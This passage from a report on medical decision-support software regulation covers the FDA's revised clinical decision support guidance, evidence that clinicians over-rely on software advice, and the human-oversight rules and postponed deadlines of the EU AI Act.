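| A single recommendation | A device | Exempt in practice if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Urgent decisions | Failed the third criterion | Fail the fourth criterion |
| Description of the basis | More detailed | Most relevant information first, with more detail available |

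"Exempt in practice" means that the FDA still considers the software a device but does not intend to enforce the requirements. One example is software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute the difference to the fourth criterion.

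The revision therefore relaxes the rules for slower decisions more than for urgent triage. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's approach to urgent decisions is effectively unchanged, and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". A score that predicts deterioration over the next three days could be hard to classify.

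Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure for companies with complex or secret algorithms, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Busy staff are more likely to read a short description than a long one. But the legal test is whether the software is intended to let professionals review the basis for its advice, which they may never do. The closest the guidance comes to addressing this is a note that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing. In the eye-tracking experiment, intensive care doctors had four explanations on the screen but showed no clear sign of consulting them more when the advice was unsafe.

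### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, names automation bias. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on it.

The article doesn't require a points-based score or any other interpretable model. Awareness is also a modest goal, given how the trained physicians in Pakistan performed. A hospital would learn more by counting how many wrong recommendations its nurses reject.

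In the Geneva panel, human review of automated decisions was the feature participants considered most important, with 84% giving it priority. Their support can't show whether a reviewer with a full waiting room would do more than approve the software's answer.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's original list of stand-alone uses included emergency patient triage, so the earlier date probably applies to software at the triage desk. Ward software that the law treats as part of a medical device may have until August 2028.
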